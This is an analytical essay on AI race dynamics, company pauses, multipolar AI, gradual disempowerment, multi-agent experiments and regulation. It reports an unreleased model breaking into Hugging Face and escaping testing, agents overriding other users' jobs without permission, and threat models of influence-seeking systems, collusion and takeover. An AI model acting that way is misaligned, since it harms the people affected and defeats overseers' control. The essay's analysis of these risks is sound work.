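Once the risk is high enough, each of two competing companies would rather stop if the other does too. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because the first to stop knows that its rival will see this and have no reason to continue. If they find out slowly, each may keep racing because it expects the other to, and a disaster eventually becomes certain.

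The result is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes a race more dangerous, because the two papers are about different kinds of information. Knowing how capable a rival is can frighten a company into cutting corners, but a company that knows its rival has stopped can stop too. A developer that wanted to slow the race would therefore publish proof of its pauses and keep quiet about its latest breakthroughs.

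Trust also matters in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each company may suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. If the suspicion is strong, both companies race until disaster, even if neither is that type. With moderate trust, they may stop immediately or race to disaster, depending on what each expects the other to do. Better monitoring can then make things worse for a while, because a company that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait and stop second.

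Real people also seem to respond to rivals more than a simple calculation of risk would suggest. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and higher immediate rewards, but also a growing risk, which reached a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Unsafe choices arose partly from a taste for risk, but also from early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind. Participants bore the risk of their own choices, whereas an AI developer would impose much of the risk on others, so the experiment may understate the temptation to choose unsafe development.

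In July 2026, 1,224 employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development. The letter, which Thezvi reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes every company and country as being under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

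### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

Several AI companies have published frameworks that set out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what precautions the companies would then take. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model with "High" capability in biology, for example, could help a novice make a known biological weapon, and OpenAI promises not to release it without adequate safeguards. A "Critical" model could create new kinds of threat, and OpenAI promises to halt its development until the company has specified suitable safeguards.

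The framework also has a clause about competitors. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and it may lower them only if it

- judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- publicly acknowledges the change, and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

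Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the updated framework focused on this clause. The clause makes sense for some kinds of misuse. If anyone can already get instructions for an attack from a rival's model, OpenAI prevents little harm by refusing to give them. This reasoning doesn't apply to a model that acts on its own against people's wishes, because a second such model adds further danger however badly the first one behaves.

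The requirement to stay more protective than the rival prevents the simplest race to the bottom. If two companies both followed it, neither could undercut the other. But a third company without the requirement could still lead both to weaken their safeguards. Suppose safeguards are scored out of 10, OpenAI is at 8, and a careless rival releases a model at 3. OpenAI could go down to 4. If the rival then dropped to 1, OpenAI could drop to 2. The only remaining check would be OpenAI's own judgment of whether the overall risk had risen meaningfully. Ten companies could each correctly judge that their own contribution to the risk was small, while the total rose a great deal.

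The framework faced its first serious test in August 2026. OpenAI thought its forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and a separate unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI paused two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release. It also put on hold its largest planned reinforcement learning run and much of its research on Astra and cybersecurity.

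OpenAI gave up some speed when its rivals were close. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company also increased its monitoring, at a computing overhead of about 20%. If that overhead applied to all its work, and computing power were the only constraint, a five-month project would take six months. This is the kind of delay that the race model describes, since few customers would see any benefit from the monitoring.

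OpenAI also began rewriting the framework while its models were approaching the highest level, Critical. It had said in the 2025 version to expect an update before then, and the changes it announced made its precautions stricter. Still, a company that can rewrite its rules just as they begin to constrain it could also loosen them. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's leadership makes the final decisions, although the board can reverse them. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first OpenAI model to do so, and described stronger safeguards for its release.

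### Anthropic's training delay

Anthropic had also delayed a model for safety reasons before 2026. In February 2025, shortly before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its safety staff warned that the model might help people make biological weapons. Anthropic was then closing an investment round that valued it at more than $61 billion, and competitors were rushing to release their own models. Amodei ordered more tests, which took almost a week and showed that the model was less capable than his staff had feared, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which cites Bloomberg. He described the delay as painful.

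By the autumn of 2026, Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI was speeding up its own development and that the Hugging Face incident had shown how a group of AI agents could attack targets nobody had asked it to attack. He promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic regardless of what other companies did, but thought that limiting the pace of progress would need coordination across the industry.

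On 30 November Amodei went further, announcing that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment. He called six weeks substantial, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

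Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, however. Amodei acknowledged that this work would make up for some, but by no means all, of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' abilities to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees were following them.

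*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate that the announced six-week training delay would gain two to three days before dangerous capabilities arrive, or about 5% to 7% of the delay's length. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The group expected a second measure to gain more time. Under it, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable.

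| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, if kept throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants as law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

All these figures are medians of very uncertain forecasts. A waiting period achieves more than Anthropic's delay of this training run because it applies to every new model, while the delay happens only once. A waiting period also interrupts the loop in which each model helps to build the next. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) still found 14 days absurdly short, given how serious Amodei himself says the danger is.

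A leading company that pauses alone can't achieve much more by pausing for longer. If its nearest rival is two months behind and keeps going at the same speed, the rival will reach the leader's present level in two months, even if the leader stops for a year. The pause therefore delays the best available AI by at most two months, unless other companies join in. The small leads that limit the effect of a pause also keep any one company from dominating.

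The delay is also hard to verify. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. In October, Anthropic had already described the delay as a competitive risk in the documents for its stock market listing. Tech Trenches takes this as a sign that the delay was real, since a false statement to investors carries legal penalties.

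Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors did not seem to mind. The rise doesn't show that they valued the caution, because index funds had to buy the shares that same day. Investors may also have thought that six weeks would make little difference to the company. Anthropic probably lost more through its earlier decision to hold back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei has said that by doing so the company likely gave up a significant part of a lead of several months.

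These decisions are evidence against the bleakest reading of the race models, in which no company slows down alone. They better fit the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader can take more safety precautions when its lead is larger. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the critic Karpf (2026) doubts that this goodwill would last if it seriously conflicted with profit, and notes that Amodei's worries had not led him to postpone Anthropic's stock market listing.

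Outside evaluators could make pauses easier to verify, giving the companies Fudenberg and Koh describe the information they need to stop together. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access like that of its employees, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). But competition interferes here too. Thezvi writes that the companies are not giving evaluators everything they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. A few hours after Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's leaders proposed that the industry adopt flexible limits in the future on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. They did not offer a matching delay, which would have given Anthropic a reason to extend its own.

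## Many AI systems acting on one another

If no AI developer gets far ahead of the others, the future will probably be multipolar, with many powerful AI systems working for different owners. Hanson and Drexler expect such systems to keep one another in check. Bostrom and Yudkowsky doubt that this would protect people for long, and Christiano and others have described how people could lose control to many AI systems even if none of the systems tried to take it.

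### How rival systems could restrain one another

Hanson relies on law. In 2009 he compared people in a world of far more capable machines to pensioners choosing a country to retire to. Pensioners have little labour to sell, so it matters more that their neighbours respect their property than that they share their values. They can live comfortably among younger, stronger and quicker people, because those people also depend on courts and contracts for protection from one another. Machines that traded among themselves would need similar rules, and robbing human owners would weaken those rules.

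This protection may not extend to everyone. Colonial governments enforced contracts among settlers while taking land from the people who already lived there, so a legal system can survive the robbery of a group too weak to defend itself. Hanson's argument is strongest while machines still need human customers, workers or judges.

Drexler argued in 2019 that developers can make it very hard for AI systems to collude. Suppose a developer asks five systems to look for hidden dangers in a plan. To deceive the developer, all five would have to hide the same danger, because one honest report would expose the others. The developer can make this harder by training the systems differently, giving them different tasks and information, and rewarding each for finding faults that the others missed. To collude, a system would then have to guess what the others would report.

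### Bargains and copies

Yudkowsky thinks such arrangements would fail once AI systems could reason accurately about one another's code. Each could then check whether another would keep a promise, and twenty superintelligences with different goals might agree to share the world's resources and leave people out. People could not join the agreement because they can't read the code well enough to trust it. Bostrom made the related point that AI could make treaties easier to monitor and enforce. Nobody can yet read a large neural network well enough to tell whether it would keep a promise, so an agreement of the kind Yudkowsky describes remains speculative.

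AI systems might also combine for commercial reasons, as the computer engineer Wei Dai suggested in a comment on Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). Human organisations become harder to coordinate as they grow, partly because their members want different things. AI systems could avoid this problem by adopting a common goal or becoming copies of one another. Some countries might forbid such mergers, but a country that allowed them would gain an advantage, and one AI might end up running its whole economy. Competition could therefore turn a multipolar world into a singleton.

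Copies of one model can act alike without agreeing to. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents running on the same model tended to react the same way to a shared message about other drivers, so they crowded onto one road and left the other underused. Of the 240 human participants, 129 averaged less than an hour per journey, while none of the agents did.

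A second experiment, *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), gave nine agents a choice between two services, one able to complete six jobs and the other two. If the agents chose independently, with the best possible odds of picking each service, they would complete 7.4 of the eight jobs on average. Groups that shared the same record of past successes left capacity unused. They left less unused when each agent also received a different random number, but in two of the models a single number shared by the whole group had a very different effect. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) found that even trivial details can matter, as groups of four benefited more from reasoning when each agent saw a different subject line than when all four saw the same one.

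These agents' similarity would weaken any safeguard that relies on different systems making different mistakes, even though the agents weren't conspiring. Giving them different information helped, which fits Drexler's advice. The experiments did not test the harder question of whether this would also work on systems that wanted to collude.

### When many systems are safer than one

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give an argument for preferring many systems to one. Suppose a superintelligence has a 60% chance of being aligned. If there is only one, people have a 60% chance of survival. If there are a great many, about 60% of them will be aligned, and if they all bargain peacefully, the aligned ones should end up with about 60% of the world's resources. Anyone who dislikes risk would rather have 60% of the resources for certain than a 60% chance of all of them.

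Cappelen and colleagues then describe three ways this could go wrong. The systems may fight instead of bargaining. Misaligned systems may be able to destroy humanity even while aligned ones exist. Alignment may also make a system less capable, which would weaken its bargaining position.

An example with ten systems shows how much depends on these conditions. Each system again has a 60% chance of being aligned. In the last column, all ten have the same training and therefore the same faults.

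| People survive if | One system | Ten independent systems | Ten systems with the same faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one is aligned | 60% | 99.99% | 60% |
| At least six of the ten are aligned | 60% | 63% | 60% |
| All are aligned | 60% | 0.6% | 60% |

Ten independent AI systems are far safer than one if a single good system can protect everyone, but far more dangerous if a single bad system can destroy everyone. Bank fraud is closer to the first case, because banks can often block or reverse a payment. An engineered disease is closer to the second, because nobody can easily recall it once it has spread. The balance between attack and defence may therefore matter more than the number of systems, and it may differ from one threat to another.

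The last column is also relevant today, because most AI services run on a few general models. A thousand companies using the same model provide much less protection than a thousand independent systems would.

A balance of power could also leave only some people in control. In reply to Christiano, the researcher Carl Shulman imagined AI systems taking over the United States and China while Japan's AI systems remained under human control, with both kinds of state surviving. Most people would not call this a success, but it involves neither a singleton nor human extinction.

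### Harm without a hostile agent

Classifying AI systems as aligned or misaligned leaves out harm that comes from the systems' situation. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe wrote in 2019 that people usually describe AI risks as accidents or misuse, and so look mainly at the last step before the harm. They called for more attention to structural risk, which arises from the incentives and relations among actors.

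Suppose, for example, that AI helps one nuclear-armed country track its rival's missile submarines. The rival fears losing its nuclear weapons in a surprise attack, so it prepares to launch them on less evidence of an attack. The first country notices and does the same. A false alarm could then start a war, even though the tracking system worked as intended and nobody misused it.

In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch applied similar reasoning to companies. He described a "production web", in which automated firms trade mostly with one another and people gradually lose the ability to direct them. In a hypothetical example of how this could begin, ten delivery firms each spend £10 per delivery, including £2 on managers who set prices, plan routes and approve contracts. An AI manager does the same work for 20p.

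| Situation | Cost per delivery | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every firm has human managers | £10.00 | £10.50 | £0.50 |
| One firm automates and cuts its price | £8.20 | £9.80 | £1.60 |
| Another keeps its managers and matches the price | £10.00 | £9.80 | −£0.20 |
| Every firm has automated | £8.20 | £8.70 | £0.50 |
| One firm brings its managers back | £10.00 | £8.70 | −£1.30 |

The first firm automates to earn more, and the others follow to avoid losses. Competition then brings profits back to 50p per delivery, where they started, but no firm can afford to reverse the automation. Even keeping one person to approve large contracts would cost 60p per delivery, turning the profit into a 10p loss.

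Customers pay £1.80 less, so at first this looks like ordinary progress. The danger grows as suppliers and customers automate too. Their systems negotiate contracts faster than people can read them, and experienced managers retire. Bringing people back now costs more than £2 per delivery, if it is possible at all. If the AI managers then find a profitable practice that harms people, such as lobbying against safety rules, an owner who objects can stop their own firm from doing it, but the other nine will take its customers. In Critch's story, the automated firms eventually use up resources that people need to survive. Replacing any one firm's AI would hardly change the result, because the pressure comes from competition between the firms.

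The firms could escape this trap if all ten had to employ the 60p approver, because the price could then rise to £9.30 and each would still earn 50p. They remain trapped only if they can't agree on such a rule, or if competitors not bound by it can take their customers.

### Christiano's two stories

The first story in *What failure looks like* is about goals that people can measure. A police force, for example, wants to prevent crime but can more easily count reported crime. An AI that tries many strategies and keeps those that lower the count may prevent some crimes, but it may also discourage victims from reporting others. At first people notice and choose a better measure. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to correct without help from AI, which is also pursuing something measurable. The same thing happens in companies and legislatures. People keep getting richer for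 a while, so there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

In the second story, training produces some systems that seek influence. They behave well because good behaviour earns them larger roles, much as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, but many of them are spread across companies, police forces and armies. Then a war or a serious cyberattack causes several automated systems to fail, and their failures disrupt others. Once people can no longer recover from such a breakdown, the influence-seeking systems have no more reason to cooperate, and people lose control without any single system having to plan the failures.

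Christiano's median expectation, unlike either story, was that people would solve enough of the alignment problem to avoid catastrophe. Shulman thought the first story was unstable, because fairly well-aligned AI would help people build better-aligned AI and undo much of the damage. Christiano worried that delegation might become irreversible before then. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he imagined people handing their work to 100 billion AI workers. By that stage people would have no other way to get the work done, and the workers could stop anyone who tried to dismiss them.

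### Hanson's objection from economics

Economists have long studied what happens when one person, the principal, pays another, the agent, to act on their behalf. The agent often knows things the principal does not and can use this to earn extra money, known as an agency rent. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson argued that Christiano's fears don't fit this research. If AI agents do twice as much for people, people might also lose about twice as much to agency rents, but they would still be better off. Hanson knew of no finding that smarter agents cause more trouble when everything else is equal. For example, he suspected that a rich twelve-year-old choosing people to manage a fortune would do better if the candidates were more capable.

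Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined this objection in 2020 and found that the research settles much less than Hanson supposed. Economists almost always assume that the principal is at least as rational as the agent, and Carlier and Davidson found only two papers that assumed the reverse. Most models also assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do and that courts can enforce the contract. Such models therefore can't show whether an AI would find a harmful action that its owner had never thought of. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, still finds the economics and law of agency a useful framework for dealing with AI agents.

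Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his argument needs only ordinary agency rents, as long as AI systems can accumulate them. People could become richer in absolute terms while their share of influence shrank. Suppose people control resources worth 100, growing by 3% a year, while AI systems control resources worth 1, growing by 20%. After 30 years people have 243 and AI systems 237. After 40 years people have 326, but this is only 18% of the total. The harm comes later, if the two sides compete for something scarce or fight. But Carlier and Davidson pointed out that anyone can copy an AI cheaply, so competition among AI agents might keep their rents low.

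### Gradual disempowerment and its critics

In 2025 the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues gave the name "gradual disempowerment" to a step-by-step loss of human influence as institutions come to depend less on human labour and consent. Institutions serve people partly because they need them. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs workers. If AI can fill these roles, people may still vote and hold shares, but doing so will put much less pressure on institutions. *Position*, a version of the paper they presented at a machine learning conference, gives the example of a state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits and so has little reason to represent its citizens.

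Kulveit and colleagues argue that problems in the economy, politics and culture would make one another worse. Companies that no longer need workers could use their profits to influence the state, and AI-made news and entertainment could make it harder for citizens to organise. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies how people use chatbots, predicts an intermediate stage in which people compete against teams of humans and AI before they compete against AI alone. If the teams win because they are efficient, and their human members defer to values that aren't their own, important work could drift away from human values while people are still doing some of it.

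*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* challenges the first step, arguing that people who lose their wages may still own shares, land and companies. If AI systems own nothing, all the income goes to people, and if they do earn money, governments can tax it. Human owners would also still decide which culture to pay for. A few people would probably own most of the wealth, so the essay expects concentrated power rather than the disempowerment of everyone. It also questions whether the few dozen people who run leading countries and AI companies would let competition take away their control if honest, superintelligent advisers were warning them. Its guess is that everyone losing power after alignment is solved is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

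In the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors replied that even perfectly aligned personal AI systems won't necessarily solve collective action problems. Each owner of the delivery firms could have an honest adviser who warned that automation would end badly, and could still go bankrupt by being the only one to act on it. But the reply is weaker for a few dozen powerful people, who could meet and make a deal.

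For most people, it may make little difference whether machines or a few dozen other people end up in control. The criticism therefore challenges the prediction that machines would take control more than it shows that ordinary people would keep power.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that accounts such as that of Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the loss of influence but none that slows it. They describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although people have often organised against unwelcome changes. He expects the anticipation of advanced AI to cause conflict, perhaps before the technology arrives. This makes a smooth decline less likely, but it doesn't show that the opposition would win.

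### A safe agent in an unsafe team

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides failures among AI systems into three types: miscoordination, when systems fail to work together despite compatible goals; conflict, when their goals clash; and collusion, when they cooperate in ways that harm others. It also lists seven factors that raise the risk, including selection pressures and network effects.

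In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied miscoordination by asking either one Claude agent or a team of nine, a manager and eight coders, to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. It could not do both, so the test measured which goal the agents sacrificed. Among the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating 27 of them at $4,000 each while discharging everyone else at $500 would cost an average of $1,445.

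Teams sacrificed safety more often than single agents did. Teams of Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than single agents, which means they missed more than 16 additional cases out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A model's results on one task did not predict how a team of its copies would do on the other.

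Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Coders on teams did their own part but often didn't run the finished program. When they did find harm, they were less likely than single agents to fix it. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. After the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points. This explanation fitted the news task less well, and it relies on another Claude model's reading of the transcripts.

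Mutual review and a group chat didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety document and put one coder in charge of the whole program's safety. A similar combination also worked best for Claude Opus 4.1 in a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals.

### One agent for everyone, or one each

In the sepsis task, all nine agents worked for the same client. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies separate agents that each serve a different user and must share a scarce resource. It compares them with a single coordinator serving every user, across 77 scenarios and up to five models. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 when the separate agents could communicate.

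| Shared resource | What counts as success | Separate agents | One coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 30% | 64% |
| Queue for merging code | Value merged before the deadline, as a share of the best plan | 81% | 92% |
| Full clinic calendar, with facts spread over several calls | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70% | 85% |

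In a fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. The coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did. The agent that placed the final order had almost always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of cases it acted before the message reached its working context. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed cases, while rerunning them unchanged fixed 46%.

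Inactivity was another problem in larger teams. In the budget setting, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher, so an agent could improve the group's total by overriding another user.

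Better instructions sometimes removed the gap. In the clinic, Opus 5's success across all scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%, when every agent was told to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call. So separate agents need not do worse. But without such instructions, users would get better results by handing everything to one system, which is a practical reason for the centralisation that Wei Dai feared.

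### From nine agents to an economy

These experiments show that AI systems that behave acceptably alone can do harm together, even when none of them is hostile. They give little evidence of how often this would happen in an economy. Srinivasan and colleagues chose goals that no team could meet, and tested only Claude models. Neither study tested collusion, so they can't settle the dispute between Drexler and Yudkowsky.

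Markets also have prices, which are how an economy usually divides scarce resources without a coordinator. In the budget setting, an agent with an urgent job could not pay another to give up its share. Hanson could reasonably expect separate agents to do better with property and trade. A hospital whose software missed most sepsis cases would also face lawsuits and would probably replace the software.

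The experiments left out other conditions that could make outcomes worse in the real world. No team had to compete for years against rivals that had removed their human staff, which is the main pressure in the scenarios Critch and Kulveit describe. The most effective remedies often relied on somebody with authority over the whole group, and Paliskara and colleagues note that groups of agents that form on their own may have no such leader.

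Larger experiments would help, but running 74 of Paliskara and colleagues' scenarios just once, with teams of Opus 5 agents, already takes about 3.4 billion tokens. Team size matters a great deal, since increasing a team from four agents to sixteen left most of it idle, and nobody has measured what happens with a million agents.

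## Laws, regulators and public pressure

Groups of AI agents may have no leader, but the companies that run them are all subject to some government. Critics of the classic argument expect governments, courts and voters to deal with AI roughly as they have dealt with cars and medicines. In that process, somebody notices a harm and works out who is to blame, courts award damages or legislators pass new rules, and developers change their conduct to avoid more of either.

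*My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, an online essay from about the end of 2023, argues that many stories of AI catastrophe wrongly assume society will overlook the danger until it is too late, or do little about it. It cites President Biden's executive order on AI safety, signed in October 2023, as one clear sign that this assumption is false. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on the day he returned to office, which shows that a political response can come sooner than pessimists expect and still not last.

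### How quickly a response has to come

This feedback can prevent a catastrophe only if

time to detect + time to agree + time to enforce < time until the harm is irreversible

Detection is complete when someone with the power to act knows about the harm. Agreement is complete when there is a rule or a judgment, and enforcement is complete when developers change their behavior.

Suppose people take three months to notice a fault, legislators take another fifteen to pass a law, and companies take six more to comply. If capability doubles every four months, it doubles six times in those two years. By then, the best models are 2^6, or 64, times as capable as the ones that prompted the law.

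If capability means the length of task a model can complete, a 64-fold increase turns a 12-hour task into one of 768 hours, or about 19 working weeks. How dangerous such a model is depends on what its users want, which computers it can reach and how well other people can defend themselves with their own better models. A model that can complete only nine of the ten stages of an attack may be harmless without an expert's help, so a small improvement that lets it complete the tenth could make it much more dangerous. Over the two years, the danger could therefore grow by much less than a factor of 64, or by much more.

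Delay also weakens some rules more than others. New York's new law on advanced AI covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. After two years a developer could match a model at the threshold with a ninth of the computing, about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, and the law would not cover the new model. A duty to report serious incidents within three days doesn't go out of date in this way, as long as it covers the right companies.

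Legislators can save time by acting before anything goes wrong, but they then have to guess what will go wrong. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) calls this an evidence dilemma, because legislating too early may entrench ineffective rules, while legislating too late leaves people exposed.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather wait for better evidence about the worst risks. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. More measurements then settled the question. But the astronomers knew they had seven years, whereas nobody knows how long there is to study AI.

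The AI Futures Project replies with the example of COVID-19. In early March 2020, some commentators extrapolated the growth in cases and expected a pandemic, while others thought this required too many unproven assumptions. The group thinks people should have acted on their best guess instead of waiting for certainty. It admits that other alarms proved false, such as the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet. Legislators can't tell in advance whether an alarm is real, so the harm from acting on a false one also matters.

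### Computer worms and carbon dioxide

Narayanan and Kapoor's favourite example of successful correction is computer security. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they write that the early internet made entirely new attacks possible, including worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next. In July 2001 a worm called Code Red infected more than 350,000 computers in under 14 hours through a flaw that Microsoft had patched a month earlier. In January 2002 Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff to put security ahead of new features. In August 2004 an update to Windows XP turned on a firewall by default.

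That response took three years, during which two more damaging worms, Slammer and Blaster, spread. The response still worked, because owners could clean an infected computer and reconnect it. Software companies later added automated testing, better patching and bounties for people who report flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the transition was painful and that government action might plausibly have reduced the harm.

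Garfinkel's example of failure is climate change, which governments failed to stop even after scientists had detected it. The climate scientist James Hansen told the US Senate in June 1988 that global warming had begun, and governments signed a treaty on it in 1992. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits only for richer countries, and the United States never ratified it. By 2023 the world was emitting about 60% more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than in 1990. Much of that gas will stay in the atmosphere for centuries, so later cuts can't undo the damage.

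The worms hurt Microsoft's own customers, who could complain to the company, whereas most victims of climate change live in other countries or haven't been born. A country that cuts its emissions also pays for it alone, while everyone shares the benefit. A chatbot that gives bad advice is like the worms, because it hurts its maker's own customers. A race between countries to build the most capable AI looks more like climate change, and may leave much less time to respond.

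### Europe's information requests

The European Union's AI Act is the most comprehensive AI law, but the EU has postponed a large part of it. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) sets out which parts apply. Bans on practices such as social scoring took effect in February 2025, and duties for providers of general-purpose models followed that August. The European Commission has been able to fine those providers since 2 August 2026.

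The rules for "high-risk" uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law moved the date to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. At the pace assumed above, the 16-month delay to December 2027 allows four doublings, a 16-fold increase. Unfairness in recruitment software won't grow in proportion, but regulators may inspect tools very different from those legislators had in mind.

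Detection was weak until recently. By May 2026 the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos Preview without getting access to it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. European officials depended on companies volunteering their models, and OpenAI did offer access to one.

The Commission first used its new powers in late August, when it sent AI developers formal requests for information. Some requests were about safety and outside evaluation, and others, sent to more than 30 companies, were about training data. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer, and can conduct its own evaluation of a model if the answers are insufficient.

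In October officials asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the cybersecurity tests in which their models broke into real systems. The companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter who say the European Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January. A fine could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

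The companies may answer that the Act doesn't cover models still in testing, and some lawyers agree. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules do apply once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Even on that reading, the Commission would step in only after an escape. A company could use a dangerous model internally for months before then, which is the period that worries people who expect AI to speed up its own development.

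OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July. If the case opens in January, formal proceedings will begin six months, or one and a half doublings, after the disclosure. The Commission has made the companies explain themselves and has asked how they changed their risk assessments. There is no evidence yet that the Commission made them change anything. OpenAI decided on its own in August to pause training and add monitoring.

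### California's reporting threshold

In 2024, two years before the break-ins, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required the largest AI developers to undergo outside safety audits, build in a "kill switch" for emergencies and accept clearer liability for harm. In 2025 he signed a weaker compromise, Senate Bill 53, which requires developers of large models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state.

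Few incidents have to be reported under California's AI safety law. A reportable incident must involve deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk starts at 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the incident didn't meet the threshold, state officials told Pho (*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). The law therefore didn't require anyone to report it, although it was the kind of small failure Garfinkel hoped people would learn from.

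On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend new rules, including requirements for outside evaluators, a kill switch and reports on a range of incidents in which developers lose control of a model. That month he also signed two laws on AI auditors. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes a state register of auditors and standards for their independence, but companies don't have to hire an auditor. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that the agencies' recommendations came out on 18 November, and legislators have yet to act on them.

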